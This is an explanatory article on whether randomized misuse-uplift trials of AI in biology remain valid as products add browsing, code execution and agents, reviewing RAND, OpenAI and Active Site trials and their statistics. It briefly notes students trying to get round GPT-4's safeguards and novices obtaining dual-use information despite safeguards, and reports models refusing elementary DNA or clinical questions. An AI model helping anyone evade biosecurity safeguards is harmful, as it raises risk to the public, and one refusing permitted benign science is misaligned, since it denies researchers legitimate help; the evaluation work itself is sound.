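# How long misuse uplift trial results stay valid as AI tools change

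## What a misuse uplift trial measures, and what changes after it

In a misuse uplift trial, researchers test whether people with access to an AI system do better at a task relevant to serious harm than people without it, usually by assigning access at random. Biological weapons are the most common subject, and researchers run similar trials on cyberattacks. AI developers use the results to support safety claims, which are statements that a specific product does not raise a specific risk beyond a stated level.

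A trial takes months. In that time, developers add web browsing, code execution, connections to outside services and autonomous agents to their products, so the product available when the results appear can differ a good deal from the one the participants used.

### How a trial works

Researchers first recruit students, professionals or subject experts to stand in for attackers, because real attackers do not volunteer. These participants' motives and constraints differ from an attacker's. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, heard this repeatedly when they interviewed 16 people who had run or were running studies of how AI access affects human performance.

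The researchers then randomly assign each participant or team to an AI group or a control group. The AI group gets the AI system, normally in addition to the internet, while the control group gets only the comparison resources, normally the internet. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in skill, patience and prior knowledge, so a difference too large for chance must come from the AI access. Both groups attempt the same proxy for the harmful task, either writing a plan, answering technical questions or practising harmless laboratory skills. Graders then score the work, ideally without knowing which group produced it.

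Uplift is the gap in performance between the AI group and the control group. Suppose that 12 of 60 people in the AI group complete the task, against 6 of 60 in the control group. The success rates are 20% and 10%, so the uplift is 10 percentage points as a difference, or 2.0 as a ratio. Two trials can match on one measure and differ on the other. Results of 2 in 60 against 1 in 60 also give a ratio of 2.0, but a difference of less than two points, while 36 in 60 against 30 in 60 also give a difference of 10 points, but a ratio of only 1.2. Where graders award marks instead of a pass or fail, researchers usually report the difference between the two average scores.

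With groups of 60, chance alone could produce the doubling in the example. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a decrease of about 3 points to an increase of 23, or from a ratio of 0.8 to one of 5.0. Because the interval includes no effect, the trial detected no statistically significant uplift. This is a null result, which is weaker than showing that uplift is zero. The upper bound, the largest uplift still compatible with the data, is 23 points or a fivefold improvement, and a safety claim has to hold even if the true uplift is that large.

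"Uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that OpenAI has used the word for the change in a model's performance from one version to the next, which involves no human participants. Anyone comparing two published uplift figures should first check that both come from studies that compare people.

Three standard terms describe how much a trial's result can be trusted. Internal validity is the extent to which access to the AI alone caused the difference between the groups. External validity is the extent to which the effect would recur with other people, tasks, settings or AI systems. Construct validity is the extent to which the trial's conditions, tasks and scores represent what the researchers care about, such as the ability to carry out an attack.

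### The thing under test is a configuration

Summaries of a trial tend to name a model, such as GPT-4, but participants use a whole configuration: the model, its tools, the system instructions that the developer places before every conversation, the safeguards that make it refuse some requests, and the usage limits. A developer can change any of these parts while the model's name stays the same. In July 2023, for example, OpenAI doubled the number of GPT-4 messages that a paying ChatGPT user could send, to 50 every three hours, a change that someone working through a long problem would notice.

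According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a single study tells us about "a specific configuration", not AI in general. The paper gives a template for a well-scoped finding: in this population and task, assignment to this kind of AI access caused a change of this size in this outcome, compared with this alternative, over this period, and any wider claim needs more evidence.

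### The two trials of January 2024

RAND, an American policy research organisation, published one of the two early trials that shaped the field. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) describe a red-team exercise, in which experts play the adversary. They divided 45 researchers into 15 cells of three, gave each cell one of four fictional attackers to impersonate, and asked for a written attack plan. The main comparison used 12 of the cells. For each attacker, one cell had the internet alone, a second had the internet and a model called LLM A, and a third had the internet and LLM B. Each cell had seven calendar weeks and at most 80 hours per member. Eight experts scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility and for operational feasibility, and the overall score was the square root of the product of the two.

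Plans from cells with a model averaged 3.30, and plans from cells without one averaged 3.52. The 0.22-point gap was well within chance (p = 0.64). The test statistic that Mouton and colleagues report implies that the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. They acknowledge that the trial could detect only changes of roughly one point or more, and that detecting a 0.22-point change would have taken a sample ten times the size.

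Participants used the two models, both unnamed and from summer 2023, only through a custom chat interface. Mouton and colleagues describe no browsing, code execution or file handling by the models; participants did their own searching. Safeguards also affected the outcome, because LLM A refused many detailed questions and its users went back to ordinary web search. The null result therefore applies to models used through a chat interface with refusals switched on. Mouton and colleagues explicitly limit it to the models of that summer and call its durability "an open question". Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports RAND's announced conclusion that language models do not make non-state groups any more likely to attack with biological weapons. That conclusion is broader because it omits the date and the two models tested.

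OpenAI published a larger trial on 31 January 2024, in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. A random half of each set had GPT-4 and the internet, while the rest, the control group, had only the internet. The rules disqualified anyone in the control group who used any generative AI, including AI answers in search engines. Participants completed five written tasks in a supervised session of up to five hours, and graders marked the answers without seeing the group assignments.

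On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. OpenAI adds in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

For security reasons, OpenAI ran the models without any tools, including browsing and Advanced Data Analysis, the feature that runs code. It concedes that these could have made the models "non-trivially" more useful. ChatGPT's paying customers already had both, so the tested configuration lagged behind the product when the results were published. However, the experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing, which no customer could buy. The students used the standard version, and some spent a good deal of time trying to get round its safeguards.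 Since the two groups used different versions, nobody can tell from the trial whether the experts gained more because of their training or because their model didn't refuse.

### What products have gained since

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* and Anthropic's *Release notes* for its assistant Claude record most of the later additions by date. The main tool features are these:

| Date | Developer | Feature | What it lets the system do |
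|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March 2023 | OpenAI | Plugins, for a waiting list | Browse, run code, call third-party services |
| 6 July 2023 | OpenAI | Code interpreter (beta) | Run code on files the user uploads |
| 25 September 2023 | OpenAI | Image input | Interpret photographs and graphs |
| 17 October 2023 | OpenAI | Browsing leaves beta | Search the web and link to sources |
| 13 February 2024 | OpenAI | Memory (first test) | Carry details from one chat to the next |
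| 14 January 2025 | OpenAI | Scheduled tasks (beta) | Act at a set time in the future |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini models | Choose and combine all of ChatGPT's tools |
| 4 June 2025 | OpenAI | Wider connectors (beta) | Draw on email, stored files and custom data sources |
| 26 August 2025 | Anthropic | Claude for Chrome | Read, click and navigate websites |
| 12 January 2026 | Anthropic | Cowork | Carry out tasks on the user's local files |
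| 23 March 2026 | Anthropic | Computer use in Cowork | Operate the programs on the user's screen |
| 7 July 2026 | Anthropic | Cowork on web and mobile | Keep working with the user's devices off |
| 29 September 2026 | OpenAI | Dots | Pursue a goal between conversations on a cloud computer |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic | Claude projects (beta) | Run parts of a job in parallel |

The early features fetched a fact or ran a calculation within a single answer, while the later ones work through many steps, some of them while the user is away. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025 and chose to treat as high-risk in biology, falls between these two groups. In November 2026 OpenAI added a wallet that lets a dot pay a merchant once the user approves the purchase. Participants in both January 2024 trials had to search, compare sources, run the numbers, and copy text between the chat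 window and the browser themselves.

Products also lose features. OpenAI switched browsing off on 3 July 2023, after finding that it could reproduce web pages in ways the company did not want, and began restoring it on 27 September. Users can also have different versions of a product on the same day. When OpenAI brought GPT-6 to ordinary ChatGPT conversations in October 2026, subscribers to the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans got GPT-6 Sol, while people on the free plan and the paid Go plan got GPT-6 Luna. At launch, OpenAI offered dots only to adults on certain expensive plans, and withheld them from individual subscribers in much of Europe. A safety claim about "ChatGPT" therefore needs to specify a configuration unless it applies to all of them.

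### Change during a trial, and change after it

A product can change while a trial is running. Developers sometimes update a model without announcing it, and one researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues had begun to see many more refusals from what was nominally the same model. The researcher warned that such an update during a three-month study means "comparing apples and oranges". If some members of the AI group use the old version and others use the new one, internal validity suffers because the group did not all receive the same treatment. If the update reaches everyone at the same time, the comparison with the control group may survive, but the trial then measures the effect of a system that changed during the study.

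Access to a model can also stop entirely. Anthropic suspended its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 and began restoring them on 1 July. A trial that relied on ordinary access to either would have lost nearly three weeks.

Trials usually use a fixed version of the model, which the developer agrees to keep unchanged until the trial ends. Later changes do not affect internal validity, because the result remains true of the configuration that participants used, but they put external validity in doubt. Fixing the version adds to that doubt by tying the result to a system that the developer will soon replace. For example, OpenAI retired GPT-4 from ChatGPT on 30 April 2025, fifteen months after it published its trial.

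People change as well as products. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that the same group, tested again six months later, would perform differently simply from having used AI more. As AI features spread through search engines and office software, an internet without AI also becomes an artificial condition for comparison. Another interviewee complained that readers confuse how well people use a system now with how well they would use it a few years after launch, once they had practised. Decisions to release a product often depend on this later performance, but a trial measures current use.

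Repeating the trial for every release is rarely practical, because each trial needs new participants and its results can take months to appear. A benchmark, a fixed set of questions put directly to a model, takes little effort to rerun. The earliest model output that Mouton and colleagues reproduce dates from 16 August 2023, and their report came out more than five months later. Active Site, a research group, ran a laboratory trial in mid-2025 and published it in 2026.

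The gaps between model releases are much shorter in 2026. Anthropic's log lists new Claude models on 11 separate dates between 5 February and 7 October, an average of 24 days apart. At that rate, about six launches would fall between RAND's first recorded session and its publication date. OpenAI put GPT-6 Sol into its work and coding products on 22 September and began replacing it with GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. The last four of Anthropic's 11 dates ran from 1 September to 7 October, a shorter period than the seven weeks that RAND's participants had to write their plans.

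Some of these launches were smaller or cheaper models with little bearing on the most serious risks, and many new features, such as shared slides or shopping lists, have none. If every release invalidated all earlier trials, no developer would ever have a valid result, but if no release did, RAND's finding about two chat models from the summer of 2023 would still apply to an agent with its own computer. Developers therefore need to know what must be true for an old result to support a claim about today's product.

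## The 2025 laboratory trial and the releases that overtook it

Both trials of January 2024 tested what people could write and did not measure whether a beginner with a chatbot could do the laboratory work. Much of that work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and struggle to put into words. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research nonprofit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, ran a trial that did measure this. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial as the largest and longest of its kind and reports no significant uplift on its main outcome. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models during the trial, so the AI group finished with different models from those it had at the start.

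### Design

The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the control group. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions.

The five tasks were pipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Cell culture, cloning and virus production were the core tasks because together they stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody carried out the whole real process. Before the trial began, they registered completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome. Participants received a goal for each task but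 no instructions, had to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Every participant used a laptop supplied by the study. For the control group, the researchers blocked AI companies' sites and the AI summaries in search engines, but left open ordinary search, YouTube, textbooks, databases and research papers. The AI group had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and could switch between them freely. Both groups could read discussion forums but not post, and neither could use email or messaging, which kept participants from consulting outside experts. Four people in the control group later admitted to using AI at least once, but excluding them did not change any conclusion.

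Before random assignment, all 153 participants took a four-hour course on using language models. It covered prompting, image and document features, and ways to limit false answers, and used no examples from the study.

The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, say that only "some relevant models" had their biosecurity safeguards removed. On either account, the AI group met fewer obstacles than a paying customer would have. But switching off a classifier does not remove the refusals trained into the model, and Hong and colleagues do not report how often the models refused.

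### Results

Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed all three core tasks, against five of the 76 in the control group. The table combines the success rates and ratios that Hong and colleagues and Active Site report:

| Outcome | AI group | Control group | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
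| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The clearest sign of help came in cell culture, where the p-value was 0.059 on a one-sided test. Such a test looks only for improvement, so it reaches significance more easily than the usual two-sided test. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in success rates widened to 79.7% with AI against 62.5% without, and became significant (p = 0.025). That comparison deserves less weight because attendance came after the random assignment and may have depended on it, and because the researchers tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. People in the AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and with fewer attempts.

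Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues later fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks. The model assumes that AI has similar effects across tasks, so the evidence from cell culture, where many people succeeded, also informs the estimate for cloning, where few did. For a typical task of this kind, the pooled estimate is a 1.42-fold improvement, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 86% that AI helps. For the three core tasks together, the raw ratio was 0.79, but the pooled estimate is 1.32 because it also reflects the better results on other tasks. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, so 1.42 is a best guess that a new trial would have to confirm.

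Partial progress points in the same direction. The researchers divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 monitored steps. For 21 of them, all but the final completion of cloning, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group reached the step. (Active Site's own summary counts 16 of 17 steps.) This tally is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who never starts a task also misses every later step in it. An early lead therefore carries over to later steps, and the 22 comparisons amount to far fewer independent ones. A separate analysis used only the furthest step each person reached in each task. It estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

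### Why the null result is weak evidence of no effect

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but far fewer did. They calculate that at the control group's actual completion rate of 6.6%, the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. Odds are successes divided by failures, so an odds ratio of 2 here means a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

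The control group had five completions, so the AI group would have needed about 13, more than two and a half times the control group's rate, for a statistically significant result. Active Site notes that when only about 6% of some 76 people per group succeed, one or two lucky participants can change the result. Two more completions in the AI group would have put it ahead of the control group.

The counts still provide some evidence. Completions of four and five are about 2.4 times as likely if AI makes no difference as if it doubles the odds of success, and about six times as likely as if it triples them. Someone who began by thinking "no effect" and "doubled odds" equally likely should therefore shift modestly, to about 70% for no effect. If the alternative were tripled odds, the figure would be about 86%.

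For a safety claim, the upper bound on the effect matters more than the p-value. On the main outcome, the data are compatible with this AI access making novices up to 2.6 times as likely to succeed, or raising their success rate by up to 6.9 percentage points. The trial is therefore evidence against a fivefold increase in their chances of success, but it cannot rule out a doubling.

Forecasters responded to the result with similar restraint. For the Forecasting Research Institute, Parry and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before any of them knew the outcome. The median forecast was 12% for the control group and 27% for the AI group, so most respondents had expected a large effect. After learning the real figures, they lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak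 in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of the 65 who answered the second survey did not change their estimate. They took the result as evidence about the models available at the time and expected the AI group to do better in later repeats of the trial, with median forecasts of 7% for 2026 and 11% for 2030.

### A treatment that changed twice

At the first session the AI group could choose among OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, its GPT-4.5 and GPT-4 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 family, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers added GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. Counted in sessions, participants had GPT-5 for the last 12 of the 39 and Opus 4.1 for the last five. (One caption in the paper places GPT-5's arrival in the fifth week, but 7 August fell in the seventh.)

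Everyone in the AI group gained each new model on the same day, so the comparison with the control group stayed fair. It estimates the effect of offering novices a choice of the leading models available from three companies on each day of that summer. OpenAI's models accounted for 41.7% of the tokens (word fragments that language models process) participants used, Gemini 2.5 for 32.6% and Claude for 25.7%. The result is an average over all these models and the whole period, and Hong and colleagues give no separate estimate for any one model.

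Such an average can mislead. In a hypothetical trial of 39 sessions, the models available at the start speed up people's progress by 20%, and a new model that everyone uses for the last 12 sessions speeds it up by 100%. The average over the trial is (27 × 20 + 12 × 100) / 39, or about 45%. That is more than double the old models' effect, but a developer who cited it in a safety claim about the new model would understate the uplift by more than half.

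The average in the real trial probably reflects the earlier models even more. The tasks took days or weeks, and participants who had already finished one could not benefit from a later release on that task. Half of the AI group had succeeded at cell culture about a month into the work, before GPT-5 was released on 7 August. Comparing sessions before and after that date would not isolate GPT-5's effect, because by then participants had six weeks of practice and a different mix of tasks. RNA quantification, for example, opened only at session 23. Comparing people who used GPT-5 with people who did not would not isolate its effect either, because participants chose whether to use it.

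Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, counts more releases than the paper does. In a post for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, he writes that four new frontier models launched during the trial, but he does not name them. The researchers may have added only two because they blocked models from every other company.

Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, six months after the last session and nearly eight months after the first. By then all three companies had released newer models. The paper cites safety documents for Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, models that no participant had used.

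### Which tools the AI group had

Hong and colleagues define AI access by model family, without listing the tools the models could use. They included ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models and excluded everything else, such as Grok or GitHub Copilot. Their usage data consist mainly of prompts, tokens and time spent, and a token count cannot be used to tell whether a model searched the web or ran code to produce its answer. The paper records that participants uploaded images and that the training course covered document handling, but it does not mention web search by the models, code execution or agents.

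Such tools existed by then. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), dated 25 February, four months before the first session, describes a feature that searches the internet in many steps, reads files the user provides, and writes and runs Python code. From April, o3 and o4-mini could also choose and combine all of ChatGPT's tools. A participant with an ordinary paid account would have had these features. But the trial's models ran without safety classifiers, which suggests the developers made special arrangements for it. Such arrangements can leave tools out, as they did in OpenAI's GPT-4 trial.

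ChatGPT agent, the browser-operating feature that OpenAI treated as high-risk in biology, came out on 17 July, three weeks into the trial. The paper does not state whether the AI group could use it. Its absence from the list of additions proves little, because the list covers models and ChatGPT agent was a product feature. It is therefore unclear whether any participant had agent features, which weakens both a developer's use of the null result to support a product with such features and a critic's dismissal of the trial as chat-only.

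The study let participants use AI only during their four-hour sessions. An agent would therefore have helped them little in any case, because its main advantage is that it keeps working while the user is away.

### How participants used what they had

In the AI group, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model work out why an experiment has failed. That figure covers only OpenAI's and Google's services because the exported Claude data did not include files, so the 40% includes anyone who uploaded images only to Claude. In his METR post, Righetti cites the figure as a possible sign that participants were slow to learn how to get the most from AI, but he adds that more data is needed to know whether images help.

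Participants in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but individual use over the whole trial ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. In both groups, people named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group became less confident that AI was helping, while the control group became more confident that it would have helped them.

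Hong and colleagues found no link between heavier AI use and success at cell culture, and argue that more use does not simply lead to better results. Their estimate is too imprecise to settle this. The 95% interval for the odds ratio, for a standard increase in use, runs from 0.71 to 2.73, so heavier use could have somewhat reduced the odds of success or more than doubled them. People who are struggling may also ask more questions, which would hide a real benefit. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found from the chat transcripts that the models often gave wrong advice, so poor use of AI does not fully explain the low uplift.

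### The limits that the researchers set

Hong and colleagues put "Mid-2025" in the title of their paper and state the limits of their result. They supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials and tested skills one at a time, so they draw no conclusion about whether a novice could set up a working laboratory or complete a whole project alone.

They are just as cautious about later AI. They say the result may be unsuitable as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", or of what happens once people build further tools on top of the models, such as easier interfaces and connections to automated laboratory equipment. They also point to newer systems built for biology, such as Biomni Lab, which make fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences, and they expect novices to become better at getting help from AI as they grow used to it. These changes would all tend to raise uplift, so an upper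 bound from 2025 may be too low for a later product.

Righetti, writing for METR, gives a reason to suspect that the trial's result was low even for 2025. He writes that such a trial measures a model's ability together with the participants' skill in using it, and that other companies may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. An eight-week trial with beginners would miss much of that improvement. Despite these limits, he takes the result as a sign that the risk in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from test scores. Before the trial, o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. For later models, he wants regular laboratory trials, with quicker tests of each release in between.

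## The view that a result covers only the tools that were tested

Hong and colleagues declined to apply their result to AI with further tools built on it. People who take the strictest view apply the same caution to every trial. They hold that a result covers only the configuration participants used, so if a developer adds browsing or an agent, the new product is untested. To defend this view, they need to show that changing the configuration can change uplift substantially and that nobody can tell by how much from the old trial's data. They don't need to prove that the new feature is dangerous.

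A simple calculation supports this view. Suppose a task has only two hard steps, and beginners with only the internet have a 10% chance of getting through each. If the two chances are independent, 1% of beginners finish. An AI system that raises the chance at one hard step to 50% would bring that to 5%. In a trial with 77 people per group, that means about four completions against one, too small a gap to be statistically significant. If the developer then adds a feature that does the same for the other hard step, 25% of users finish, or about 19 people in 77. The trial of the earlier version gave a null result, but the updated system makes beginners 25 times as likely to finish as they would be with only the internet. In practice, people who do well at one hard step tend to do well at the next, which would make the jump smaller, but a feature's effect would still depend on which obstacles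 remained when it was added.

### Tools that take over part of the work

New tools often do things that participants used to do themselves. In both January 2024 trials, people ran their own web searches and copied text between windows, which they wouldn't have to do with a product that can browse. Uplift rises if the step was slowing people down or stopping them.

Whether researchers can estimate the size of the gain from an old trial depends on how closely it tracked participants. Active Site logged chats, searches and screen time, and tracked how far each person got. Researchers can use records like these to estimate how many hours a step took and how many people got stuck there, which puts an upper limit on what automating that step alone could achieve. They can't make these estimates from a trial that recorded only final scores. Even detailed records don't show how many of the people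 who got stuck would have finished if they had got past that step, because they never reached the later ones.

Tools can also correct errors that the participant could not spot. Hong and colleagues point out that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer. In the cloning task, the models often suggested the wrong materials. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the control group did, but asked for the right ones about as often. A tool that checks answers, by running an analysis in code or consulting a database, would therefore raise uplift by catching errors that beginners miss. Access to several models may help in the same way, because participants can ask one to check another's work. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) mention this effect in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities. Their guidance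 on uplift trials draws on interviews with people who have run them.

Success rates alone can't show how much harm the wrong answers did, because someone who failed on bad advice gets the same score as someone who failed through clumsiness. Experts can assess the harm by reading transcripts. Rodriguez and colleagues did this for the 2025 trial and found that a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong materials and method, while a 2026 model recommended the right ones. This is good evidence that one barrier has weakened since the trial. It doesn't show how many participants would have succeeded with correct advice, because they would still have had to do the work by hand.

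Other features reduce the skill needed to ask the AI for help. Several practitioners interviewed by McCaslin and colleagues had found that participants given AI use it less than researchers expect. Some do not realise, for instance, that they can upload a photograph of a failed experiment. If a tool sent live video from the laboratory bench to the model, participants would not need to know this, and they would have much less to describe in words. Uplift would rise, probably most for the participants who were worst at asking for help.

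Researchers can look for signs of this in an existing trial by checking whether people with more AI experience gained more from access. Hong and colleagues did so for cell culture and found no significant difference (p = 0.12), but this is weak reassurance. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, such a comparison needs about four times as many participants as a test of the main effect, and the 2025 trial was already too small to test its main outcome well.

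### Safeguards that tighten or loosen

Tighter safeguards lower uplift for anyone who cannot get around them, and looser ones raise it. Researchers can count refusals in the chat logs, but that misses some of the safeguards' effect. McCaslin and colleagues note that a safeguard may also produce a harmless but unhelpful reply, which a beginner could easily mistake for the model's best answer. Even if researchers could count every intervention, they would need a second AI group with the safeguards off to learn what participants would have achieved without them. Active Site ran its models without safety classifiers, so researchers cannot tell from its data how much the classifiers would have reduced uplift.

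Published experience with safeguards is mixed. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of novices working on computer-based biology problems, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with both beneficial and harmful uses, despite the safeguards. Professional biologists, however, complain of too many refusals. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Opus as erratic within a single release. In one week, the model refused to answer elementary questions about DNA but freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses.

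In September 2026, the same researcher and a colleague put one question about clinical research to six models. Claude Opus 5 and four models with downloadable weights answered it, but the newer Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. A notice in the product said that Opus 5.5 was more capable and therefore had stronger safeguards. One question is only an anecdote, but the notice describes a real problem for anyone reusing an old trial. The release increased the model's ability, which raises uplift, and tightened its safeguards, which lowers uplift. Nobody could tell from a trial of Opus 5 which change had the larger effect.

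### Users who get better with practice

Practice can raise uplift even if the product doesn't change. Of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed, the only one who worked at an AI company expected little uplift in someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. But *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that participants may do better at first because a new tool excites them, and that this gain can fade with the excitement.

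Even a long trial offers little evidence on the effect of practice with AI, because participants are learning the task itself over the same weeks. Active Site also gave its AI course to both groups, so its trial cannot measure the course's effect. It could have estimated the effect of training by giving extra training to a random half of the AI group.

### A control group that ages

Uplift is measured against a control group, so it also changes when that group's resources change. Search engines now put AI answers above their results, and AI writes a growing share of the pages they list. Control participants with "only the internet" therefore get some help from AI, which lowers measured uplift even though nobody has become less capable.

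Suppose 6% of people succeed without AI today and 12% succeed with a product. Two years later, AI in ordinary search has raised the control group's success rate to 12%, and 18% of people succeed with the product's latest version. The difference is still 6 percentage points, and the ratio has dropped from 2.0 to 1.5. Neither measure has increased, yet the product's users now succeed three times as often as people did without AI. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem, in which a slowly rising baseline hides a large change in what people can do.

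Researchers can keep the baseline fixed by denying the control group access to AI, as Active Site did with firewalls. McCaslin and colleagues quote Anthropic's phrase for the same idea, "2023 level online resources". This design measures what AI adds compared with having no AI. It becomes more artificial each year, and harder to enforce, because a firewall can block an AI company's website but not an ordinary web page that AI wrote. Another of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees observed that cheating is also easier than in a drug trial, where the control group probably has no way to get the drug.

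The alternative is to give the control group the internet as it is now, including AI answers, and measure what the product adds. This answers a different but also reasonable question, and the uplift will usually be smaller. Two uplift figures can therefore differ only because the researchers chose different control groups. Researchers can't correct an old figure from the old data, because the trial recorded only how the control group did with the resources available then. They need a new control group to measure how much better people do with today's resources.

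### What practitioners and methodologists report

Researchers who run these trials worry about the same changes. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025, and revised their paper in May 2026. The interviews covered 16 studies with a median of 110 participants, and six of the studies were on biology. The team grouped the difficulties into nine challenges and rated each on a three-level scale by how much it stems from features peculiar to language models.

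The only challenge to receive the highest rating was that the treatment can change during the study without anyone telling the researchers. The interviewee who saw new refusals from nominally the same model gave the fullest example. When the interviewee's team began designing its study, publicly available models could run code and install software tools. By the interview, the team could no longer get the earlier version to compare with the one that refused. Access to fixed snapshots would prevent this.

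Another of the nine challenges is interpreting results across models and time. Paskov and colleagues give it their lowest rating for novelty, because experimenters in every field have to judge how far a result generalizes. Established methods from those fields still largely apply, although AI makes the problem more frequent or more severe.

The interviews are good evidence that practitioners meet these problems, but weaker evidence of how much the problems matter. Paskov and colleagues found many of their interviewees through referrals, and most worked in the United States. They also did not measure how much any trial's result changed when its configuration changed. Their paper supports the claim that results can go out of date, but gives no estimate of how fast.

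*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists "model version generalizability" among the threats to external validity, giving the example that findings about GPT-4 may not apply to GPT-4o or later versions, even on similar tasks. An added tool would fall under a separate entry, on differences in configuration or mode of access between the system studied and the one in use. For a new version, the paper suggests describing generalisation as "uncertain" and in need of replication or a transport analysis, which statistically adjusts a result to fit a different setting.

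The same guidelines allow researchers to extend a finding to other AI systems that they name in advance, if the necessary assumptions plausibly hold. In effect, anyone who wants to extend a result must justify doing so. The guidelines are new, and according to the paper, nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

### If every result expires, can any trial inform a release?

The main objection is that if a result covers only the exact configuration tested, no eight-week laboratory trial could inform a release. Righetti, writing for METR, reports that AI companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, while the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four people more than a year.

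The rule also has no obvious stopping point. If usage limits and system instructions are part of the configuration, then doubling a message allowance creates an untested product. Active Site's trial would become three trials, split when GPT-5 arrived and again when Claude Opus 4.1 did, and none would have a complete result. Every update would also invalidate alarming results along with reassuring ones. A developer whose product had shown large uplift could add a feature and declare the finding out of date.

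Defenders of the strict view can reasonably be stricter about extending a reassuring result than an alarming one. Most of the changes described above raise uplift, so they undermine a null result but tend not to undermine a finding of large uplift. The main exception is a tightening of safeguards, which a developer would have to demonstrate.

The reply to the practical objection is that a trial can be useful without covering the next product. Its result still describes the configuration it tested and can guide later tests. Righetti calls the 2025 trial a "mid-2025 snapshot" and values it partly because it showed how well novices do without AI, a question on which experts had disagreed. He argues that if a later trial found an uplift of, say, 15 percentage points, people would now be better able to judge what that meant. In Active Site's control group, 6.6% completed the core tasks, so a 15-point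 uplift from that baseline would put the AI group at about 22%, more than three times the control group's rate.

Researchers can use the same 6.6% to work out how large a new trial should be. By the standard formula, a trial needs roughly 320 people per group, about four times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% on a two-sided test. That estimate depends on how hard the tasks are for unaided beginners, so it would hold however much the models had changed, as long as the new control group had similar people, tasks and resources.

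Developers can also warn readers how a result is likely to become outdated. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a developer's safety report predict how much a model's performance may improve over the next three to six months as people find better techniques and tools. For models with downloadable weights, which a developer cannot recall, they ask for a prediction covering 12 to 24 months.

Under the strict view, a developer releasing a new product could cite Active Site's upper bound for the models of summer 2025, but could not apply that figure to the new product without new evidence. Either a longer message allowance or an agent with its own computer would end the result's coverage, although only the agent is likely to change what a beginner can do.

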